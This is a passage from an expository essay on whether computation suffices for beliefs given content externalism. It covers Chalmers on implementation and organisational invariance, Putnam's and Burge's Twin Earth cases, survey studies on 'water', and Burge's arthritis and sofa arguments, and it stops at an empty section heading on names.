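# Content Externalism and Whether Computation Is Enough for Beliefs

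## What computational sufficiency claims, and where content could limit it

Content externalism is the view that what a person believes, wants or intends depends partly on things outside that person, such as the substances around her, the community whose language she speaks or the history behind her words. Computational sufficiency is the thesis that running the right computation is enough for having a mind and many particular mental properties. The two views are in tension because a computation seems to go on inside a system, while on the externalist view, which belief a system has depends partly on things outside it.

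### Beliefs, contents and duplicates

Suppose Anna looks at a glass and believes that there is water in it. Her belief is an *intentional state*, which in philosophy means a mental state that is about something, whether or not it involves acting on purpose. Desires and intentions are intentional states too. The *content* of a state is what it represents, which in this case is that there is water in the glass. Hoping that there is water in the glass would be a different type of state with the same content, while believing that there is milk in it would be the same type of state with different content. The *extension* of her word "water", or of the concept behind it, is the set of things it is true of, including what is in the glass, what comes out of the tap, and most of what is in the Pacific.

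Now imagine Bea, an *internal duplicate* of Anna, which means that the two are exactly alike inside, though their surroundings and pasts may differ. Bea also believes that there is water in front of her, but her glass holds some other clear liquid. Her belief is false, so she lacks the knowledge that Anna has, even though nothing inside them differs. A *supervenes* on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B, so philosophers say that knowledge does not supervene on a person's insides.

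This result about knowledge is unsurprising, since a person can only know what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* compares knowledge to mosquito bites. A surgeon's perfect copy of a mosquito bite is not a mosquito bite, because no mosquito made it. The entry sets knowledge aside as too easy a case of externalism, and it treats beliefs *of* a particular thing as nearly as easy. For example, Anna can believe of the particular water in her glass that it is cold only if that water exists.

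The dispute concerns ordinary beliefs that people report with "that", which can be false without becoming different beliefs. So far Anna and Bea share such a belief, and only its truth differs. Content externalists claim that a larger change in Bea's surroundings or past could change the content itself, so that she would believe something else while remaining Anna's duplicate. Content that can differ between internal duplicates is *wide*, and content that they must share is *narrow*. Internalists hold that duplicates must share all their contents. Both sides can agree that beliefs are inside the person, because a state can owe its identity to something outside without being outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* illustrates this with Donald Davidson's example of sunburn, which must come from the sun but is still on the skin.

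### When a physical system runs a computation

Hilary Putnam brought the idea of the mind as a computation into philosophy in the 1960s, and it is now usually called computational functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, defines it as the thesis that the functional roles of mental states are, or supervene on, computational roles. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the approach, defines it as the thesis that cognitive states are computational relations to representations that have content. The second definition assumes that representations have content, so it cannot help answer whether computation is enough to produce that content.

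David Chalmers's version is the better one to test because it does not take content for granted. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012) defends two theses. The first is computational sufficiency, and the second, computational explanation, is that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognitive processes and behaviour. Chalmers wrote the paper in 1993, and it circulated for years before the *Journal of Cognitive Science* published it in 2012 with commentaries and a reply.

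Both theses need an account of *implementation*, the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out. Without one, they might be empty. John Searle argued that even his wall runs a word processor under a suitable interpretation.

Chalmers begins with the finite-state automaton, a machine with a list of possible inputs, a list of internal states, a list of outputs, and rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′). Each rule gives the next state and the output for one combination of state and input. A coin-operated turnstile will serve as an example. It has two states, locked and unlocked. One of its rules is (locked, coin) → (unlocked, click), and another is (locked, push) → (locked, no output). The definition then runs roughly as follows:

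A physical system P implements an automaton M if some mapping f from P's states, inputs and outputs to those of M meets this condition: for every rule (S, I) → (S′, O′) of M, being in a state that f maps to S while receiving an input that f maps to I reliably causes P to enter a state that f maps to S′ and produce an output that f maps to O′.

Many physical states can count as "locked", so a turnstile made of springs and one made of circuits can implement the same automaton. But the definition requires every rule to hold, including rules for inputs that never arrive. Chalmers uses this requirement against Putnam's 1988 argument that almost any object implements every finite-state automaton because its successive physical states can be paired with those of the automaton. Such a pairing matches what the object did over some period, such as ten minutes. It does not guarantee what the object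 would have done in a different state, so the object does not implement the automaton.

A single label like "locked" describes a brain or a computer poorly, because each has many parts that affect one another. Chalmers describes such systems with the *combinatorial-state automaton*. Its internal state is a vector [S¹, S², S³, …] with one element for each part, and its rules specify how each element's next value depends on the whole previous vector and the input. A Turing machine can be described this way, with one element for the state of the head and one for each square of the tape. To implement a combinatorial-state automaton, a physical system must divide into parts that correspond to the elements and change as the rules specify. These parts are naturally read as distinct physical regions.

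Dividing a finite machine's state into separate elements adds no computing power, since some finite-state automaton will always have the same input-output behaviour, but it does restrict which physical systems can implement the computation. With 1,000 elements and ten possible values for each, there are 10^1000 total states, and each must lead to the right successor. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would meet this requirement at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000), which makes it extremely unlikely that Searle's wall implements a word processor.

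Under this definition, a system that implements a complex computation also implements many simpler ones, so a system generally doesn't perform just one computation. The definition also doesn't mention content. Chalmers leaves it out deliberately because he thinks content is too poorly understood to serve as a foundation. He points out that a Turing machine with randomly chosen rules could be implemented even though it may have no sensible interpretation. If all implementations of some computation do share a content, that has to be shown by further argument.

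### From organisation to mind

All implementations of the same computation share a *causal topology*, the pattern of interaction among their parts, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers calls a property an *organisational invariant* if a system keeps it through any change that preserves this pattern. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, or replacing a neuron with a chip that responds to the same inputs with the same outputs.

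Most properties do not depend only on a system's causal topology. An aeroplane moved to the ground with its causal topology intact is no longer flying. If we replace the digestive organs bit by bit with metal parts that interact in the same pattern, eventually no food breaks down, so there is no digestion. Digestion implements some computation, as every physical process does, but a computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything. Chalmers claims that minds are different, and that a system has most of its mental properties in virtue of its organisation.

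He argues for this separately for two groups of properties. The first is psychological properties, such as belief, learning and perception. Following David Armstrong and David Lewis, he characterises these by their causal roles, meaning what causes a state, how it affects other states, and what behaviour results. He concludes that systems with the same causal topology have the same psychological properties, because their states play the same roles.

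Conscious experience needs another argument, because having a certain feel does not seem to be a matter of playing a role. Suppose that a brain and its silicon counterpart had the same topology but different experiences. If we turned one into the other a few neurons at a time, there would have to be two systems along the way that differed in experience but in less than a tenth of their parts. We could then install the second system's silicon circuit beside the first's neural one, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience, for example from red to blue, while the topology stayed the same, and so did everything the person could report or do. Chalmers finds it absurd that the person could fail to notice such a change, however often someone flipped the switch.

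A combinatorial-state automaton can describe any causal topology, provided that each part has only finitely many states that matter to the others. Anything that implements the automaton for a brain therefore shares the brain's causal topology and all its organisational invariants. If mental properties are among these invariants, implementing the right computation is sufficient for having them. In a note added in 2011, Chalmers limits the claim to sufficiency under the actual laws of nature, because he thinks an organisational duplicate without consciousness is possible in principle.

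In his commentary *The causal topography of cognition*, Stevan Harnad (2012) argues that a computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. Chalmers replies to such objections that a simulated hurricane is not a real one only because hurricanes essentially involve wind and air, and that nobody has shown that minds essentially involve any such ingredient. If Harnad is right, computation is not sufficient for anything mental. The externalist objection is narrower, and an externalist can make it while accepting all of Chalmers's account of implementation.

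### The exception for the environment

Chalmers himself makes the first concession, excepting from invariance any property that supervenes partly on the environment. Knowledge is one such property, since a system that knows something no longer knows it if moved to a place where it is not true, even though the system's organisation is unchanged. He adds that belief is another, on construals that make its content depend on context. In such cases, the causal topology supplies only the internal contribution.

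He does not think this weakens the thesis much. A brain alone does not guarantee knowledge or wide content either, so computation plus environment can do whatever brain plus environment does. He claims only that computation can supply what the brain itself contributes, including the narrow content of a belief, "if this exists".

The comparison with the brain is fair, because if surroundings partly fix content, that is no reason to think silicon worse off than neurons. But the concession may be larger than its place in the paper suggests. Chalmers himself gives belief as an example of a property that systems with the same topology share, provided they are appropriately related to their environment. If most everyday beliefs have wide content, that condition applies to most of them. In his 2011 note, he goes further and writes that computation cannot wholly explain intentional states in general,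 because environmental properties and, in his view, conscious properties play a part in them.

Chalmers's reply to the commentators, *The Varieties of Computation*, treats content mainly as a question about explanation, judging by the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*. Michael Rescorla had objected that descriptions of wide content explain more in cognitive science than descriptions of causal topology. Chalmers answered that organisational descriptions reveal the mechanisms of cognition, which descriptions of content do not, and that organisational descriptions omit neural detail that often does not matter. He also accepted that there are several legitimate notions of computation. None of these points implies that causal topology fixes wide content, and the encyclopedia's entry concludes that a combinatorial-state description does not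 determine it.

### The limiting argument

Chalmers's exception becomes a general argument once the externalist's claim is added to it:

1. Which computations a system implements depends only on its internal organisation, so internal duplicates implement the same ones.
2. Some contents differ between internal duplicates: one has a belief with that content and the other does not.
3. So no internal computation suffices for having a belief with one of those contents.

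If Anna has a certain belief and her duplicate Bea lacks it, this shows only that no computation they share is enough for the belief. A quite different system might still run a computation that is enough. To conclude that no computation is enough, the externalist has to hold that *anyone* with the belief could have had a duplicate without it. The usual thought experiments support this stronger claim, since they do not depend on how the believer is arranged internally.

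Chalmers restricts his thesis to the actual laws of nature, so a counterexample also needs duplicates that those laws permit. They plainly permit a community that uses one word differently from us. Putnam's Twin Earth case requires a liquid with a different chemistry and all of water's everyday behaviour, and it is less clear that the laws permit one.

The conclusion concerns only particular contents. It does not imply that the duplicate has no mind, or even that she lacks a belief corresponding to Anna's.

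Premise 1 looks safe on Chalmers's definition, as long as inputs begin at the edge of the body. Tyler Burge disputes it. According to Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Burge holds that a change in content may change which computation a system performs. Shagrir (2001) argues that a system implements several formal structures at once, and that aspects of content determine which of them is its computational structure. But he says this makes computation depend on the system's surroundings only if psychological content does. Egan's *Individualism, Computation and Perceptual Content* accepts both premises, at least for theories of perception. It argues that these theories identify computational states by their internal features and typically assign wide contents to them.

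Philosophers disagree even about which view of premise 1 is orthodox. The abstract of *Computation, external factors, and cognitive explanations* presents internal computation as the standard assumption, whereas *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends that view and describes its denial as dominant.

Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal deny premise 2. They hold that the duplicates in the famous cases think the same thing, for instance about a broader kind of liquid that includes both water and its lookalike. Brie Gertler challenges the whole dispute, arguing that no way of drawing the line between internal and external sorts the recognised externalists and internalists correctly. Still, most philosophers who take a side accept the premise. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 58% of 1,514 respondents accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, against 26% for internalism.

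## How the physical environment fixes content: Twin Earth

The limiting argument needs two people who are internally alike but believe different things. Hilary Putnam presented the best-known case in *Meaning and reference* (1973) and at greater length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). He was asking about words, so extending the case to beliefs requires a separate argument.

### Putnam's two assumptions

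Assume that every creature with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, but they clearly differ in meaning. Philosophers therefore distinguish a term's extension from its *intension*, which is roughly the concept that goes with it. According to Putnam, theories of meaning came to rest on two assumptions that nobody had challenged:

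(I) Someone who knows what a term means does so simply by having the right psychological state.

(II) The meaning of a term, in the sense of its intension, determines its extension.

Putnam uses "psychological state" narrowly, to mean a state that does not presuppose the existence of anything except the person in it. Ordinary jealousy is not narrow, since a man can be jealous of his neighbour only if the neighbour exists.

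Together, the assumptions imply that a speaker's narrow psychological state determines the extension of her words. The state fixes the intension, by (I), and the intension fixes the extension, by (II). The same follows on the views of Gottlob Frege and Rudolf Carnap, who thought that meanings were abstract objects and not mental ones, because they still took grasping a meaning to be a psychological state. If Putnam can describe two speakers in the same narrow state whose words have different extensions, at least one assumption must be false.

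### The speakers of 1750

Twin Earth is a planet very much like Earth, where many people speak English. But the liquid in its rivers, seas and taps is a different compound from H2O, with a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water by looking, tasting or drinking. The inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth would assume that the word means the same there as at home until they tested the liquid and found that it was not H2O.

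Today, some people on each planet know what their liquid consists of, and that knowledge might make them psychologically different. Putnam therefore moves the story back to about 1750, before either planet had the chemistry to find out. Oscar lives on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth matches him in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" was true only of H2O, just as it was in 1950, and that his counterpart's word was true only of XYZ. He concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". The two were in the same narrow state but their words had different extensions, so narrow state does not determine extension.

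Putnam argues that Oscar's word already excluded XYZ, rather than being true of any clear, drinkable liquid until chemists narrowed it. He supports this with an account of how samples can fix an extension. Suppose Oscar defines "water" by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water", rather than by listing properties. He means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and he presupposes that this stuff is the same liquid as most of what people around him call "water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, he will withdraw the definition. Two samples are the same liquid only if they agree in their important physical properties, and discovering whether they do may take any amount of research. So Oscar's samples can give his word an extension that nobody in 1750 could have stated. If someone had shown him XYZ, he would have called it "water" and been mistaken.

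Archimedes' word for gold is a more realistic example. Suppose a piece of metal would have passed every test he had, but modern tests show that it isn't gold. It would still have behaved differently from his other samples in some experiments. For instance, it might have separated into two metals when melted. Putnam has no doubt that if Archimedes had watched this and then learned that the piece had a different structure, he would have agreed that it wasn't gold. This suggests Archimedes had been using the word for whatever shared the hidden structure of normal samples, not for whatever passed his tests.

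Putnam states the rule more exactly in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. There are two ways to take the definition "this is water":

(1′) For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample *in W*.

(2′) For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample *in the actual world*.

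On (1′), water is XYZ in a world where XYZ fills the glass. On (2′), the actual sample sets the standard for all worlds, so the glass in that world contains no water. Putnam thinks speakers intend (2′). This makes "water" what Saul Kripke calls a *rigid designator*, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world where it refers to anything. Water is then H2O in every possible world, even though chemists had to discover this and could imagine evidence against it.

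Putnam keeps (II) and gives up (I). He counts a word's extension as part of its meaning, so Oscar and his counterpart mean different things by "water" even though they are in the same psychological state.

### From words to beliefs

The limiting argument is about the contents of beliefs, but Putnam says that Oscar and his counterpart could have the same thoughts. If he is right, the case shows something only about language, not about what a computation leaves open in the mind. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, argues that Putnam is wrong.

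Burge's speaker, Adam, and his counterpart on Twin Earth both live in the present but have never learned any chemistry. Burge calls the Twin Earth liquid "twater". When both think the words "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope", Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles, while his counterpart hopes that there is some twater. In the report of Adam's hope, the word "water" identifies the liquid and also captures how Adam thinks of it, as a report of content should. Replacing it with "H2O" or "the liquid that covers two-thirds of the Earth" may make the report false, because Adam does not think of water in those ways.

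Burge gives two reasons why the counterpart lacks Adam's concept of water. First, he has had no way to acquire it. He has never come across water or spoken to anyone who has, and no word in his language translates ours. Second, if he did have the concept, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, such as the belief that there is water in front of him when he looks at a glass of XYZ. Yet he formed these beliefs just as Adam formed his, and they serve him just as well, so it seems arbitrary to call his false and Adam's true. If a joker tells both men "Water lacks oxygen" and both believe it, Adam's new belief is false, but his counterpart's is true if XYZ contains no oxygen.

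But a difference in truth does not always require a difference in content. Burge himself begins with the example of Alfred, who believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If someone had put an identical-looking rotten apple in its place, Alfred's belief would have been false, but he would have thought of the apple in the same way, applying the same content to a different thing. If "water" works like "this" or "here", Adam and his counterpart also apply the same content to different things, and Twin Earth does not support externalism about content.

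Putnam encourages this reading. He says that "water" has an "unnoticed indexical component", because water is whatever bears a certain relation to the water around here. An *indexical* is a word such as "I" or "here" whose extension changes with the context while its meaning in the language stays the same.

Burge tests the suggestion that "water" is an indexical by sending Adam to Twin Earth. Still speaking English, Adam looks at a stream of XYZ and says "Water flows in that stream". If "water" meant "the same liquid as what we call 'water' around here", he would be right, because "here" now refers to Twin Earth. But Putnam agrees that there is no water on Twin Earth, so Adam is wrong. Unlike "here", "water" kept its extension when he travelled. The word has a different extension on Twin Earth because people there speak a different language, and any word can differ between languages. If some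 other community used "bachelor" for male senators, that would not make our word an indexical. Indexicals may well help to introduce a word, as when someone points and says "this is water", but the word need not remain indexical afterwards.

This seems right about the English word, and Putnam's own (2′) already holds the actual sample fixed. It is less decisive against the view that the relevant "here" is the place where the speaker learned the word, since that place stays the same when Adam moves. Theories of narrow content try to use that idea. Burge can still point to beliefs that do not seem to concern the believer's location. For example, Adam might believe that some glasses somewhere contain some water at some time, and his counterpart does not believe that.

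If Burge is right, Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" needs correcting. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of Burge's essays objects that the slogan suggests only external reality distinguishes the twins. The reviewer thinks the twins' thoughts themselves differ, and that meanings are in the head even though surroundings help determine what they are. Similarly, a sunburn is on the skin, even though it counts as a sunburn only because the sun caused it.

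Burge's version isolates the physical environment slightly less well than Putnam's. Both of his communities contain chemists, and he leaves out the speakers of 1750 because he finds them harder to interpret. He says the difference between the twins comes mainly from their physical environments, but that their communities mediate it. Still, he thinks someone who had dealt with water and held a few elementary true beliefs about it would probably have the concept of water even without other speakers.

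### Whether the twins are duplicates

Human bodies consist largely of water, so Adam's body contains H2O where his counterpart's contains XYZ, and strictly speaking the two are not internal duplicates. Burge accepts this but says it doesn't matter, because the same argument works for substances that Adam does not ingest, such as aluminium.

The objection matters even less to the question of whether computation is enough for beliefs, because the twins don't need to be physically identical as long as they run the same computation. On David Chalmers's account of implementation, they run the same computation if the parts of their brains interact in the same pattern, whatever fills their cells.

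### Whether "water" covers both liquids

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes two forerunners of Crane and Segal's reply that the twins share a concept covering both liquids. Eddy Zemach argued that pointing at samples in 1750 could not have singled out H2O, and that Putnam simply stipulates that it did. D. H. Mellor argued that people choose their specimens to fit what they already know about a kind, so the specimens cannot constrain the use of the word. Externalists have since put less weight on the original act of naming and have allowed the meanings of such words to change over time.

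Putnam concedes that a word can cover two substances. "Jade" applies to both jadeite and nephrite, which feel alike but differ chemically. He says that if H2O and XYZ had both been common on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. If the local samples had shared nothing except their appearance, anything with that appearance would have counted as water. These concessions do not help the internalist much, because in each case the word's extension still depends on what the local samples turn out to be. The internalist has to say that Oscar's word covered XYZ no matter what was in the rivers around him. Burge replies that anyone who says this about water must say the same about aluminium and helium, a result he finds completely implausible.

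Putnam also concedes, more usefully for the internalist, that which properties are important depends on people's interests, and that someone who is using XYZ as water may sometimes refer to it as water. If Oscar cares only about drinking and washing, XYZ has every property of water that is important to him. Putnam answers that structure, meaning what a liquid ultimately consists of, is what normally matters. That may be true for Archimedes and his gold, but it is less obviously true for people who want a glass of water.

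Philosophers also dispute whether chemistry supplies the kinds that the argument needs. *Water is not H2O* observes that externalists have often assumed that the ordinary kind water corresponds to a chemical kind, because this would let scientists discover what the ordinary word is true of. Sören Häggqvist and Åsa Wikforss argue that the externalist picture depends on the view that microscopic structure makes a kind what it is, which philosophers of science widely reject. Raatikainen (2021), in *Natural kind terms again*, defends the picture and thinks its situation is not as bad as they claim. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's verdict about Twin Earth cannot stand without Kripke's essentialism, from which Putnam later distanced himself.

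The limiting argument could hold even if chemistry does not settle every borderline case, because it requires only that surroundings affect some contents.

### What ordinary speakers say

Burge treats it as obvious that XYZ is not water and says he will not argue for it. Tobia, Newman and Knobe have since tested whether other people agree, in *Water is and is not H2O*. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read a story about a liquid, a metal or a type of animal on Twin Earth. The researchers took the main stories from another researcher's earlier study to avoid shaping them to fit their own hypothesis. In those stories, the thing looked and behaved just like water, gold or tigers but had a different underlying nature. Participants chose between saying that the thing was a member of the kind, that it was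 not, and that it was a member in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, not truly one at all.

| Kind | Member in one sense, not in another | Simply a member | Simply not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |

When the liquid did not resemble water, 81% said that it was simply not water. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For things with the familiar appearance, average agreement was 4.73 that they belonged to the kind in a sense, and 4.39 that in a sense they did not. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

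People's judgments also depend on context. In a third experiment, 456 participants were more willing to count the Twin Earth thing as a member of the kind when the question concerned a town ordinance than when it concerned a science department's rule. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern for genetically modified salmon, both in an online sample of 150 people and among 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. They think the most natural explanation is that words for these kinds have two sets of criteria, one for appearance and one for underlying nature. *Ambiguous Reference*, by Shaun Nichols, Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon, defends a similar view, on which the conversational setting determines which reading a word takes.

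Jussi Haukioja and colleagues have obtained results that are hard to reconcile. The three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) suggest that people give weight to both appearance and underlying nature, and that their judgements vary by degree with how similar a new sample is to familiar ones. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) presented similar scenarios to 600 participants, using three sets of questions. The results did not support the two-sense view and were consistent with underlying nature being the only criterion.

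Answers also vary with culture and expertise. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, describe a ten-country study by Edouard Machery and colleagues, in which Indian and Indonesian participants were less inclined than Americans to let chemical structure decide whether a liquid was water. More educated participants were more inclined to do so. Mazzuca and colleagues themselves asked 46 Italian chemists and 45 laypeople to estimate how much H2O there was in various liquids. For liquids called "water", such as river water, chemists' average estimate was 96% and laypeople's was 69%. For other liquids, such as tea, the averages were 68% and 51%. In a further experiment, laypeople rated how typical each type of water was. Their ratings closely followed other laypeople's ratings of how central it was to human life, and had no relation to estimates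 of H2O. Chemists' typicality ratings also followed centrality, but estimates of H2O helped a little to predict them.

These results count against the idea that Putnam's verdict is obvious to every competent speaker, but they do less damage to externalism itself. In the water case, 79% of the participants in the first experiment chose an answer on which the liquid was, in at least one sense, not water, and the externalist may need only one such sense. Neither side should rely much on this figure, though, because most people today have heard that water is H2O, so an internalist can say that they exclude XYZ because of something in their own heads. The two sides disagree about what Oscar's word was true of when nobody knew any chemistry, and asking people today to classify XYZ does not settle that. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), by Michael Devitt and Brian Porter,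 rejects intuitions about reference as a test altogether and argues for studying how people use words.

### Beyond natural kinds

Water, gold and tigers are natural kinds, groups whose members share an underlying nature whether or not anyone has discovered it. Because of this shared nature, a sample can largely determine what a word refers to. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with an invented word, "n-water", for water found in North America. Nobody could introduce it just by pointing at a lake in Michigan and saying "stuff like that", because the definition would cover all water. So the argument from samples may apply only to words for natural kinds.

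Putnam thinks the Twin Earth argument applies to most nouns. If the "pencils" on Twin Earth were organisms, although everyone there believed about them exactly what we believe about pencils, he thinks we would say they aren't pencils. But he admits that people might also use "pencil" for anything that meets a loose description, and that a word like "hunter" just means one who hunts. Burge is more cautious about the argument, saying it may work only for certain attitudes, most clearly those that involve everyday natural kinds. For the rest, he relies on a different argument, about a person's linguistic community.

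Externalists may also be able to argue from perception instead of natural kinds. In *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, Farkas discusses a case adapted from Burge in which the objects a man perceives are small shadows. She notes that this type of argument does not appear to depend on natural-kind words.

### When there is no liquid at all

Suppose that a community's rivers and lakes are empty, and that the clear, drinkable liquid its members seem to find there has always been an illusion. If water fixes the content of thoughts about water, it is unclear what these people are thinking when they seem to think about water.

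Burge allows that the deluded community might have the concept of water even though no water exists, if its members talked about the supposed liquid in enough detail, for instance by giving chemical analyses that distinguished it from twater. Scientists can also form a concept of a chemical before anyone has found a sample of it. But Burge finds it incredible that Adam, knowing as little as he does, could have the concept in a world with neither water nor other speakers. In that world, nothing in Adam himself would make his word mean water rather than twater.

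This leaves the harder case of a deluded community in 1750, which has many speakers who know no chemistry. They reason about "water" and look for it just as Oscar does. If they have a concept, its content cannot come from a liquid, and an internalist will ask why Oscar doesn't have the same concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Paul Boghossian, Segal and others the more general worry that if people can have contents about things that never existed around them, externalism seems to be false in principle.

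The externalist could reply that the deluded speakers have a different concept from Oscar's, perhaps one that is true of anything with the right appearance. This seems better than saying that they have no thought at all when they say "water", which is hard to believe of people who behave so sensibly. Putnam's remark about samples that share only their appearance lends some support to this reply. If the reply is right, what is inside Oscar still does not determine which concept he has, so the limiting argument keeps its second premise. The drawback is that Oscar could not tell just by thinking whether his concept of water is tied to a hidden structure or only to an appearance.

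## How a linguistic community fixes content

In 1750, nobody on Earth or Twin Earth could have distinguished H2O from XYZ, but for many other words, some speakers know far more than the rest about what the word applies to. Putnam argued that other speakers rely on these experts for the extensions of their own words. Extending this idea to beliefs gives *social externalism*, the view that their content depends partly on how a linguistic community uses its words.

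### Elms, beeches and the division of linguistic labour

Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and he says his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. But his word "elm" was still true only of elms and "beech" only of beeches, so he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. He therefore thinks the difference in extension cannot come from a difference in his concepts.

Putnam's concepts of elms and beeches may differ in that he thinks of elms as the trees people call "elms" and of beeches as the trees people call "beeches", but this difference alone doesn't determine which trees he means. On a Twin Earth where the two words are switched, his duplicate has the same thoughts running through his head and the same dispositions, but means beeches when he says "elm". Both men think of "the trees people call 'elms'", and the phrase picks out different trees because the people around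 them use the word differently.

The case of aluminium is similar. Suppose that metallurgists on Earth and Twin Earth can tell aluminium pans from molybdenum ones, but nobody else can. Suppose also that pans on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum and that the names of the two metals are switched there. Two people who know nothing about metals, one on each planet, could be in the same psychological state when they say "aluminium" and yet refer to different metals.

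People who wear gold rings care whether the rings are gold, but they can leave the testing to others, because the community as a whole has ways of recognising gold that most of its members lack. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. He compares a word like "gold" to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than to a hammer, which one person can use. He conjectures that every linguistic community has some words like this, though "chair" is not one of them and "water" became one only with the rise of chemistry. Philosophers call it *deference* when someone uses a word with whatever meaning it has for others, such as experts or earlier speakers.

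Ordinary speakers still have to know something to acquire a word. If a man points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, Putnam does not count him as having acquired the word "tiger". He must know the *stereotype*, a conventional idea of what tigers are like, which includes stripes. The stereotype need not be accurate, and tigers that lost their stripes would still be tigers. Communities also set different standards for what speakers must know. English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards but not elms from beeches, and another community could require both.

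### The man with arthritis in his thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) applies a similar idea to beliefs. He imagines a man who has many true beliefs about arthritis, for instance that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also comes to believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. This cannot be true, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. When his doctor tells him this, he is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

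The second step changes only the man's social environment. Here he lives in a community where "arthritis", as doctors use it and dictionaries define it, also covers various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. His life, physically described, is the same up to the moment when he tells his doctor about his fear. He has the same pains and hears and says the same words at the same times.

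In the third step, Burge concludes that the man in this second community does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had arthritis. The man's word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, he has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. He has other beliefs instead, and the one about his thigh may be true. So the contents of his beliefs differ between the two situations, although nothing inside him does.

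Sawyer (2003) notes in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* that this argument is not a deductive proof. Internalists can interpret the second situation differently, but then they have to reinterpret much of what people say about one another's beliefs.

The case suits the limiting argument better than Twin Earth does. It needs no exotic liquid, and Burge explicitly holds fixed whatever states lead from the man's inputs to his outputs, so the man runs the same computation in both communities.

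The argument also applies to more concepts, because it does not depend on a hidden structure like that of water. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge says he could have used a colour adjective, a social role term or an action verb instead. He needs only a concept that someone can have while partly misunderstanding it. Frances (2016), in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*, guesses that hundreds of millions of English speakers use "arthritis" appropriately without knowing its definition.

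In another way, however, the case is weaker. The limiting argument needs a duplicate for *anyone* with the belief, and Burge's patient has one because he only half understands the word. McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, describes Arthur, a medical researcher who understands arthritis perfectly but has not yet named it, and whose community has no word for it. Arthur's belief that arthritis is painful does not seem to depend on anyone's use of words. If so, a computation that included Arthur's full understanding might be enough for beliefs about arthritis, at least if his concepts of joints and inflammation don't depend on his surroundings either.

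Burge also reverses the thought experiment. A man correctly takes "arthritis" to apply only to joints, but in an imagined community that uses the word more widely, he would be mistaken about it. Burge says that the man would not have the concept of arthritis there. McKinsey finds this absurd. In his example, rheumatologists vote one evening to widen the word, and everyone hears the news except one man who has gone to bed early. Surely that man will not have lost his concept of arthritis by morning. This is not quite a fair test, since Burge holds that contents change only gradually when a person's surroundings change. But the speed of the change does not affect McKinsey's main point, which is that someone who can think about inflammation of the joints seems able to do so whatever his neighbours mean by "arthritis".

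### Doubting what sofas are for

Burge later offered a case that does not depend on partial understanding. Sawyer describes its subject, A, as someone who reliably recognises sofas and knows what everyone says about them. A comes to suspect that everyone is wrong and that sofas are really works of art or religious artefacts. He proposes reasonable tests of this theory and is willing to accept the results.

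B is A's duplicate, but he lives in a place where the things that look like sofas are works of art or religious artefacts, and most would collapse if someone sat on them. Burge calls them "safos". B thinks that most people take them for furniture, and he begins to doubt that they are furniture. A has false beliefs about sofas and true ones about what other people think, while B has true beliefs about safos and false ones about what other people think. The objects differ as well as the community, so the case involves more than a difference in word use.

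A seems to understand the word "sofa" as well as anyone. According to Burge, competent speakers arrive at a definition by reflecting on typical examples, and those examples can show that the definition is wrong, so someone can doubt that sofas are for sitting on without misunderstanding "sofa". Burge thinks he can adapt the argument to any substantive notion that applies to physical things, events, stuffs or properties. If he is right, the argument no longer depends on a confused believer, because even a person with the standard view of sofas could have had a duplicate surrounded by safos.

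The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* traces the water, arthritis and sofa cases to the same fact, that people can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. Someone's mistaken beliefs about one kind could then have been true of another kind that he could not have told apart from it. According to the entry, it would be unreasonable to resist these arguments by denying that we are ignorant in this way. But an internalist can accept the ignorance and still deny that a very ignorant person has the expert's concept.

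### Names passed from speaker to speaker

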